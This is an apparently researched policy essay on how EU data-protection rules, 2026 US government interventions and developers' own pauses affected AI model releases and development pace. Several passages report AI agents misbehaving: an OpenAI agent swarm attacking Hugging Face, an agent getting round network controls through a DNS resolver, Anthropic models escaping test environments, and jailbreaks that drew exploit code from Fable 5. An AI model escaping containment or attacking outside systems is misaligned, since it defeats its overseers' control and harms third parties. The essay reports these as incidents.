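|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Wait for the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, once | None |

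The study lists 68 delays and non-releases. That is roughly 11% of 375 plus 7% of 375, so a model that was late in both the EU and the UK seems to count twice.

These percentages give a minor variant of a model as much weight as a flagship. How long Europeans waited for the best model available matters more for a race at the frontier. GovAI checked this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The UK never waited for the top model, and the EU waited only once, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024. European developers could still build applications on that model as soon as American developers could.

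Some products built on models took longer to arrive. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reached the EU nine months after the US, and that Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram took 18 months.

The true number of delays could be higher. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* gives the EU figure as "at least 11%". The "at least" seems right, because a count from public sources can miss delays that nobody reported. A comparison with the US also can't detect a delay that holds up the launch everywhere. If a company spent two extra months on European paperwork and then launched everywhere on the same day, the gap between the US and the EU would be zero.

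### Why the EU waited longer than the UK

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, though not always to regulation alone. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three had no clear cause.

The main barrier was data protection law, especially where developers wanted to train on personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using such data and to assess the dangers of risky uses in advance. This may help explain Meta's high rate, because it wanted to train its models on people's Facebook and Instagram posts. Models that handle images, audio or live video also ran into more trouble than text models, probably in part because a face or a voice can identify a person more easily than most sentences.

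The UK kept very similar rules after it left the EU, but had fewer delays. GovAI says this is because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they applied to language models. The legal article *AI at Risk in the EU* also attributes much of the problem to how authorities implement the GDPR. If that's right, companies were responding more to how they expected regulators to apply the law than to its text.

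### Whether to believe the companies

The delay of Google's chatbot Bard is the easiest to explain because Google and the regulator gave compatible accounts. Google released Bard in the US and the UK in March 2023 and planned to launch it in the EU in mid-June. On 13 June it paused the EU launch after Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main data regulator in the EU, intervened (Clark, 2023, *Google delays Bard AI tool rollout in EU*). The commission's deputy head said the commission had seen no assessment of Bard's effects on people's data and had asked for one "as a matter of urgency", Gizmodo reported.

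Two days later the UK's data regulator, the ICO (2023), wrote to Google asking for the same kind of assessment. But Bard was already open to British users, so they could keep using it while Google answered.

Google launched Bard in the EU on 13 July. The Irish regulator said that before the launch, the company had given users more information and more control over their data, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). People in the EU waited nearly four months longer than Americans, but the regulator's intervention directly explains only the last month. Google may have spent the earlier months preparing for European law, or it may have put other countries first.

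The reason for the 71-day wait for Claude 3 Opus is less certain. Anthropic released the model on 4 March 2024 and opened its web version to the EU on 14 May. Heise's *Claude now also available in Europe* attributed Claude's earlier absence to data protection rules, but relied on other media reports. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude 3 now available in the EU and as iOS app* noted that Anthropic's Irish subsidiary became legally responsible for European users' data at the EU launch. That fits the legal explanation, but it would also fit a young company that needed time to set up in Europe.

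Meta had more reason to exaggerate. In July 2024 it said it would withhold from the EU a version of Llama that could handle images, audio and video, and blamed "unpredictable" regulators (Irish Examiner, *Meta blames 'unpredictable' regulators as it ditches plans*). It still planned to release the model in the UK (ITPro, *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*).

Part of Meta's complaint was true. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) reports that the Irish regulator's requests had stopped Meta from training on European users' public posts, while the UK regulator watched but did not make it stop. Yet a company that wants weaker rules also gains by telling Europeans that the rules are keeping new products from them. Giorgos Verdi of the European Council on Foreign Relations called this "a great tactic" in an interview for *Why OpenAI's Voice Mode, Meta's Llama and Apple's AI won't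 be coming* (Davies, 2024). He didn't expect companies to keep it up for long, because Europe is too lucrative a market to give up. That reasoning applies less to Llama, because Meta gave it away and so lost few direct sales by withholding it.

OpenAI's reported explanation for delaying Advanced Voice Mode, which let people talk to ChatGPT, is the hardest to accept. OpenAI launched it in the UK in autumn 2024 but initially not in the EU. Press reports cited the EU AI Act's ban on using AI to infer emotions. As Taylor Wessing points out, that ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions. It also didn't take effect until February 2025. OpenAI announced the EU launch on 22 October 2024, about three weeks after the UK launch, although the Act had not changed. OpenAI's lawyers may just have needed the time, but the ban can't have been much of an obstacle.

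The figure of 56 regulatory cases is, if anything, probably too high, because public sources often repeat the company's own explanation, and a company with an unfinished product would rather blame a regulator. But the Bard case shows that some of these delays were real, and the difference between the EU and the UK would be hard to explain if regulation had no effect.

### What the AI Act has changed so far

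GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. We can learn very little about the Act from this, because most of the study's eight years came before it applied. Its duties for general-purpose models, including those behind all the main chatbots, began in August 2025, so they covered only the study's last ten months. Even then, models already on the market had until 2027 to comply, and the European Commission couldn't penalise anyone until August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could create barriers later.

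Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine its developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also ask a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and the new powers as being for use when talks aren't enough.

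Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, expected that some of the most advanced models might now reach the EU a few weeks late. There is little evidence yet either way. Developers must publish a summary of each model's training data, and the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found 20 summaries missing on the day enforcement began (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). The lab has since added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. This suggests developers are still preparing their newest models for the EU market, but the list doesn't show whether Europeans got them on time.

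*The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September 2026, three months after selected partners. Regulation probably didn't cause this delay, because the wait began around June, before the Commission had its new powers, and was part of a staged release in which Anthropic chose who would get the model first.

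The Act might eventually affect development too. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. If so, the Commission could ask for safety measures on an in-house model. But none of these duties limits how fast a developer may advance, and the AI Office, which enforces them, is understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

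### Late access is not slower development

GovAI recorded when people in each place got access to models, so its data can't show whether any developer trained a later model more slowly. Anthropic's own researchers could keep using Claude 3 Opus throughout the 71 days.

Other figures show no sign of a slowdown. In two months, developers released six models trained with at least 10^25 calculations, bringing the total to 30, according to an Epoch AI update cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The AI Act uses the same threshold to identify the models that need the most scrutiny. We can't tell how many of these models there would have been without European regulation, but developers were still building them quickly.

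A long enough delay could still slow a developer by reducing its sales. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this argument about the US restrictions of June 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer earns back much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, and each week of delay shortens that period.

The European delays were probably too small to matter much. Suppose a model earns its revenue evenly over six months, with a fifth coming from the EU. A 71-day delay there would cost the developer about 8% of the model's revenue. If 11% of releases never reached the EU, the average loss across all releases would be about 2%.

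Data protection law can also affect development directly, by restricting what a model learns from. The Irish regulator stopped Meta from using European posts, and in September 2024 it opened an inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the risks before using Europeans' data to develop a model (DW's *Google's AI model faces probe over data use in EU*). Losing a source of data may make a model worse, particularly in European languages. Meta still built Llama 4, which it released in April 2025 everywhere except Europe.

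The effect on releases also seems to have faded. About nine in ten releases in the study reached the EU without delay, and GovAI found no publicly released model that was late or missing there in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies became better at complying and had more to gain from selling everywhere, while regulators made the rules clearer. Delays caused by unfamiliar paperwork get shorter as companies learn to do it in advance, but a fixed waiting period wouldn't.

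These release records are not a fair test of a law meant to slow frontier AI developers. The GDPR took effect in May 2018, a month before the first release in the study, and its purpose is to protect people's data. A developer can fully comply with it and still train new models as fast as its chips allow.

The record points to a limit on what a government can achieve by controlling access to its market. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, warns that strict national rules could deny people in the UK the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much, since companies might leave rather than comply. The EU has more influence because its market is bigger, but a developer that stays out of it can still build and sell its models elsewhere. The United States has more direct power over the main American developers because their headquarters and most of their researchers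 are there.

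## The US government's interventions in model releases in 2026

The Trump administration intervened in the release of American AI models three times between April and July 2026. It objected when Anthropic wanted to give Claude Mythos Preview to more organisations, imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, and asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to approved partners first. Officials worried about cyberattacks each time, but only the export controls had legal force.

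| Model | What the government did | When outsiders had access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Opposed adding about 70 organisations, in April | About 50 organisations, with no public release planned |
| Claude Fable 5 | Required a licence for access by foreign nationals, on 12 June | Public on 9 June, offline from 12 June, back on 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Imposed the same requirement | Selected partners on 9 June, offline from 12 June, back for some US organisations after 26 June |
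| GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to start with approved partners, in late June | About 20 partners from 26 June, public on 9 July |

### The limit on Mythos Preview

Anthropic set the first limit itself when it unveiled Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to a small group that included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. The company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a public release would endanger critical infrastructure, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). About 50 organisations soon had access through Project Glasswing, a programme in which they used the model to find and fix flaws.

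Anthropic then proposed giving roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos, and the White House told Anthropic it disagreed. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes this to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg. One reason was security, and the other, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, was doubt that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* names David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, among the doubters. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new participants with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

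The White House issued no public order, but Anthropic had good reason to heed its objection. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models, and the White House was only beginning to repair the relationship. In mid-June Anthropic was still looking to bring in businesses beyond the first group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. The objection may therefore have delayed the expansion by weeks and, if so, kept the model from organisations that would have used it to fix their own software.

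### Voluntary testing

On 5 May, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had renegotiated its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that its testers could see what the models could do. The agreements were voluntary, and the announcement mentioned no power to delay a release.

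President Trump postponed signing a broader executive order planned for 21 May, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He had reportedly heard from Sacks, who had by then left his government post, and from other technology leaders, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days for reviewing a model, down from a reported 90 in an earlier draft.

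The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary process. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can jointly choose trusted partners to receive early access.

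The order places the 30 days before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. A developer that used the whole period would still have its partner preview to run, for which the order sets no length. The order also rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, and one of its stated aims is for the best and most secure technology to be "deployed rapidly".

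The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of designing this process, with the Commerce Department only consulted. Some officials thought this gave a new group work that CAISI already did. CAISI could keep testing models, but officials told it to stop publishing its reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting.

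### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying it needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

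Accounts differ on who lost access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes controls that made Anthropic cut off foreign users. The government did order that, but Anthropic had to disable both models for all its customers to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

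Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. On 9 July, however, only a narrow set of American organisations had Mythos 5, Quartz (2026) reported.

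Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company in confidence that it needs an export licence. This let him act very quickly, but the legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners from every country.

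A bigger problem is whether letting foreigners use a chatbot counts as exporting it. Under the rules, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. But Fable 5's users receive its answers, not the trained parameters that make up the model. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

The department could reply that foreign companies copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. The essay responds that the same rules exempt finished software, even though a determined engineer can work out much of the original code from it. This argument seems strong, though no court had ruled on it when the essay appeared. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

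### Was the danger real?

The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The case for acting at once is that nobody can undo a cyberattack. If a foreign attacker might already be using the jailbreak, the government can suspend access first and argue about the evidence later. A lawyer writing in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this persuasive, and it is a sensible way to handle a serious threat when the facts are unclear. A mistaken delay could cost a hospital or a bank much more than the few weeks of sales a company loses in a mistaken suspension.

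By Anthropic's account, the facts were less alarming. When it repeated the work in Amazon's report, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, because they could have used other models. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, but CAISI was no longer publishing reviews that might have confirmed this.

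The suspension led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a small AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research.

None of this dealt with users' nationality, the only thing the order restricted. Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. The export controls therefore seem to have served mainly to make Anthropic negotiate.

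### The request to OpenAI

By 25 June, the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. An unnamed source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

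OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but it knew what might happen if it refused. Fable 5 had been offline for nearly two weeks by then, and Lutnick had told Sam Altman that he wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. OpenAI sent the government the names of customers, and officials gave feedback on them. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

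We can't tell exactly how much of that time was due to the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI didn't say when it would otherwise have released the model to everyone. Roytburg and Nolan reported that people would spend two more weeks trying to break the safeguards before launch, and OpenAI might have wanted some of that testing anyway. The request could also have delayed the start of the preview. Still, OpenAI clearly wanted a faster release. It wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

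### The backlash

Some of the sharpest criticism came from Trump's own allies. Sacks wrote that Trump had been right a year earlier to see AI as a global race that America would win by being pro-innovation, and added, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* described the underlying worry that the US government could slow American developers while Chinese developers face no such limit.

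The same article cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. But a few days later, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described China as still moving closer to a rival for Mythos. The security case for a short delay depends on which account is right, because a few weeks help defenders only if attackers can't get an equally good tool in the meantime.

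The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish", since AI companies may be worth less if the government can delay their most valuable products. Lower valuations could make it harder for them to raise money for chips, but there is little sign that this happened. OpenAI was considering delaying its stock market listing around the same time, but Semafor linked this to volatile markets and SpaceX's rocky debut.

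Many critics accepted that the government had a role but objected to how it was acting. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball complained of an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that Trump's order had ruled out mandatory approval ten days before the Commerce Department imposed something very similar. Members of Congress also questioned this new use of export controls in a letter to Lutnick, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

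Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set by law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied that standard to every developer. This is probably true, since Anthropic believes no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

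The charge of secrecy is hard to dispute. Lutnick gave no reason in his first letter, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department said publicly what a company had to do to get its model back. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework Trump had ordered in June, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as de facto licensing and noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

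The government can have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published list of hacking tests would help developers train their models to the test and might help attackers. But the government could have published the steps of a review, its time limits and a way to appeal without revealing any test questions.

### What the restrictions did to the race

The government showed that it could change release dates within days. It took Fable 5 off the market in an evening, without needing a new law. Its interventions had much less effect on the race between developers.

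Neither company gained much time on the other. OpenAI could not sell GPT-5.6 to the public while Fable 5 was offline, and Fable 5 was back for only eight days before GPT-5.6 came out. Customers could also keep using each company's older models. Chinese open-weight models became more popular on OpenRouter in June, but Axios links this to customers trying to cut costs, so it is weak evidence that the restrictions drove customers away.

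The lost sales were probably modest too. If a model earns its revenue evenly over six months, as in the earlier estimate for European delays, 19 days offline costs about 10% of that revenue and a 13-day delay costs about 7%. The real losses would be smaller, because many customers would have paid for one of the company's older models instead.

The restrictions barely affected development, except that Lutnick's order barred Anthropic's own foreign employees, apart from lawful US residents, from using Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for 18 days. Given how much Mythos had sped up Anthropic's own work, this could have set back the researchers affected. But the order didn't stop their American colleagues from using the models or Anthropic from training new ones. OpenAI's agreement with the government covered only who outside the company could use GPT-5.6.

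This exception matters because the export rules may be strongest inside a company. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether a customer's chat is an export, but says that giving a foreign employee direct access to a model's parameters probably is one. A government could use the same power to slow development by keeping foreign researchers away from the models they are building. That would be crude, since it would also slow safety research and would most affect the companies with the most foreign staff.

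It is unclear whether the interventions delayed later models. Both companies released new models within months, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Since the testing framework is secret, outsiders can't compare how long the government spent reviewing each model.

The interventions also failed to reward caution. Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch and spent weeks testing them with the American and British governments. It still suffered the longest interruption. OpenAI had also shown officials its model in advance, but had to wait because the model was capable, regardless of how careful OpenAI had been.

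Developers did get a reason to involve the government earlier, since a company would rather fix a problem before launch than lose a product afterwards. This encourages useful testing of finished models but doesn't slow work on the next one. The NSA's new threshold could even encourage developers to conceal what their models can do, because a model that scores just below it on hacking avoids the extra review. The AI startup founder Siméon Campos warned that companies could try to game such benchmarks.

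## What developers did after calling for a slower pace

Anthropic's founders wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety too. By September 2026, Amodei had concluded that this race to the top also needed a slower pace.

Competition improves the kinds of safety that customers notice. When a model is unreliable, users complain and the developer hurries to fix it. Once one company has a fix, its rivals need one too. Competition works less well for precautions that customers can't see. Anthropic often cites its safety framework, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous, as an example that rivals followed. But Meta took another 17 months to publish one. Pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that any particular company will be safe enough, so a race to the top still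 needs minimum rules for developers that ignore it.

Some frameworks cover development as well as release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficient safeguards. If a model reaches the "Critical" level during development, OpenAI must also have safeguards for the development work, even if it never plans to release the model. That rule could slow research, which the European and American restrictions on releases barely did. But OpenAI applies the rule to itself. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

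### OpenAI's first pause

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its AI agents was attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and shut the swarm down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company then paused some of its training for two weeks from late July.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. It said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run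 was still on hold. Many other jobs were waiting to be moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research first.

OpenAI also began monitoring its models more closely during training and testing. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, a developer would have about a sixth less computing power for the work itself. By Gan's formula, monitoring all of a developer's research would slow that research by about 9%, but the growth in computing power that Gan assumes would make up the loss in less than two months.

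OpenAI did slow development in this case, without waiting for its rivals. But it was responding to an accident and a possible danger in one model, rather than deciding to keep progress slower.

### From the staff letter to the September calls

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, two other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety among the senior signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter.

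The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so a company could endorse the letter without changing what it was doing.

The calls in September went further. They followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who gave a dire warning about AI. Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei, Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's leader, Demis Hassabis, all supported slowing down.

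Altman said that pacing would still allow rapid progress, but "slower than it otherwise could be", because monitoring and making a detailed case that a system is safe have significant costs. He also promised to follow Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside OpenAI (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

Some of September's cooperation had started earlier. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces those talks to an essay Hassabis published in July. He proposed something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Such a body would test finished models without limiting the pace of development.

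In late September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Trump said that people wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead of China.

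### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around the company's new security controls during an information-search test. It was not supposed to have internet access, but it found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It restarted reinforcement learning and in-house use of its frontier models on 1 October, after barring internet access during frontier training. OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. Three weeks later, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security,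 no internet access*. These findings don't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, since companies expect a serious search for flaws to find some.

OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its service for software developers running while it paused frontier model training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. By contrast, the US government's restrictions in June took a product away from customers while research continued.

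The same article reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its own models escaped test environments. If so, OpenAI wasn't the only developer to stop some training. But the article misdates OpenAI's August post, so its account of Anthropic needs confirmation from a better source.

OpenAI's two pauses lasted a total of about three weeks. If they delayed its progress through the takeoff period by the full three weeks, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 74.5% under Gan's formula for three racing developers. The pauses may still have been well worthwhile, because they gave OpenAI time to fix known security flaws, which the formula doesn't include. But a developer would need to slow down for much longer to get the benefits usually expected from pacing.

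### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. This includes cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and attempts by models to get into other systems.
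2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company also assesses the controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and oversee the response.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, so it addresses dangers inside a company that a rule on releases would miss. But it is voluntary and sets no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Companies also seem free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). If a company can replace an auditor who reports problems, and nobody else sees the report, the third layer may add little to the second.

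The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. At the same event, Trump repeated his support for building more data centres, which would give developers more computing power.

As Gan sees it, the accord can reduce danger but won't slow the race, because developers respond to extra safety work by speeding up:

| Share of computing power for safety | Research share chosen by racing developers | Chance of catastrophe |
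|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% |

Developers move faster because each extra month of delay now prevents less danger. The extra speed cancels only part of the benefit. If developers spent 25% on safety and kept their research share at 50%, Gan's formulas would give about a 46% chance of catastrophe, so moving faster adds about eight percentage points.

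Audits could instead make existing safety research more productive. A 25% increase in productivity would lower the chance of catastrophe to 63% if developers kept their old pace. But racing developers would respond by raising their research share to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. In Gan's other tests of more productive safety research, the faster race cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement.

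These figures don't predict what the accord will do, because it doesn't require companies to spend any particular share on safety, and Gan's model can't show how well an auditor would do the job. The model also leaves out accidents that fall short of catastrophe. OpenAI stopped training twice because it found its agents had escaped, so better monitoring might cause more such pauses. But they would come only after something had gone wrong, and each company would decide how long to stop.

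The signatories said it might eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. That would stop a company from abandoning its audits when they became inconvenient. But in Gan's model, the law would slow the race only if it also limited research.

### What would count as slowing down

It is almost impossible for outsiders to check whether a developer is going "slower than it otherwise could be", since nobody can observe how fast it would have gone. If AI assistance doubles a developer's speed and the developer gives up a quarter of that speed for safety, it is pacing by Altman's definition but still moving 50% faster than before.

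Four other measures would be easier to judge:

- The developer spends a smaller share of its computing power on making models more capable.
- It postpones or cancels major training runs.
- It waits before using its newest model for AI research.
- Its models improve more slowly than they did before.

Release dates are weaker evidence, because a company can delay a model's release and still use it in-house. Even so, a delayed release would be easy to announce. In mid-September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody involved in the calls for a slower pace had named a model that would be delayed as a result. OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on Astra, but that was because of the model's possible hacking ability.

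The public record by December gave a mixed picture:

| Possible sign of slowing | What happened | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Paused training | OpenAI paused for about three weeks in total | Good evidence of a short slowdown |
| Postponed training runs | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold in August | Good evidence of a delay, but its total length is unclear |
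| A wait before AI research | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for new models | Evidence of a small slowdown |
| A smaller research share | At least 73% of Anthropic's 2026 computing spending was for uses other than serving paying customers | No evidence either way, because one figure can't show a change |
| Slower improvement | METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast | Evidence against a slowdown |
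| Later releases | OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within months of July | No clear evidence of a delay |

Anthropic's wait is a useful precedent because it restricts development rather than sales. But if a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of its research only about 12% of the time, which is too little to offset much of the speed-up METR measured.

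OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 could eventually slow its research by leaving it with less money for chips. The company cited its safety work, but in June it had already considered a delay for other reasons, so the decision is poor evidence that safety concerns changed its pace. Anthropic, whose chief executive made the most detailed case for slowing down, still filed its share prospectus.

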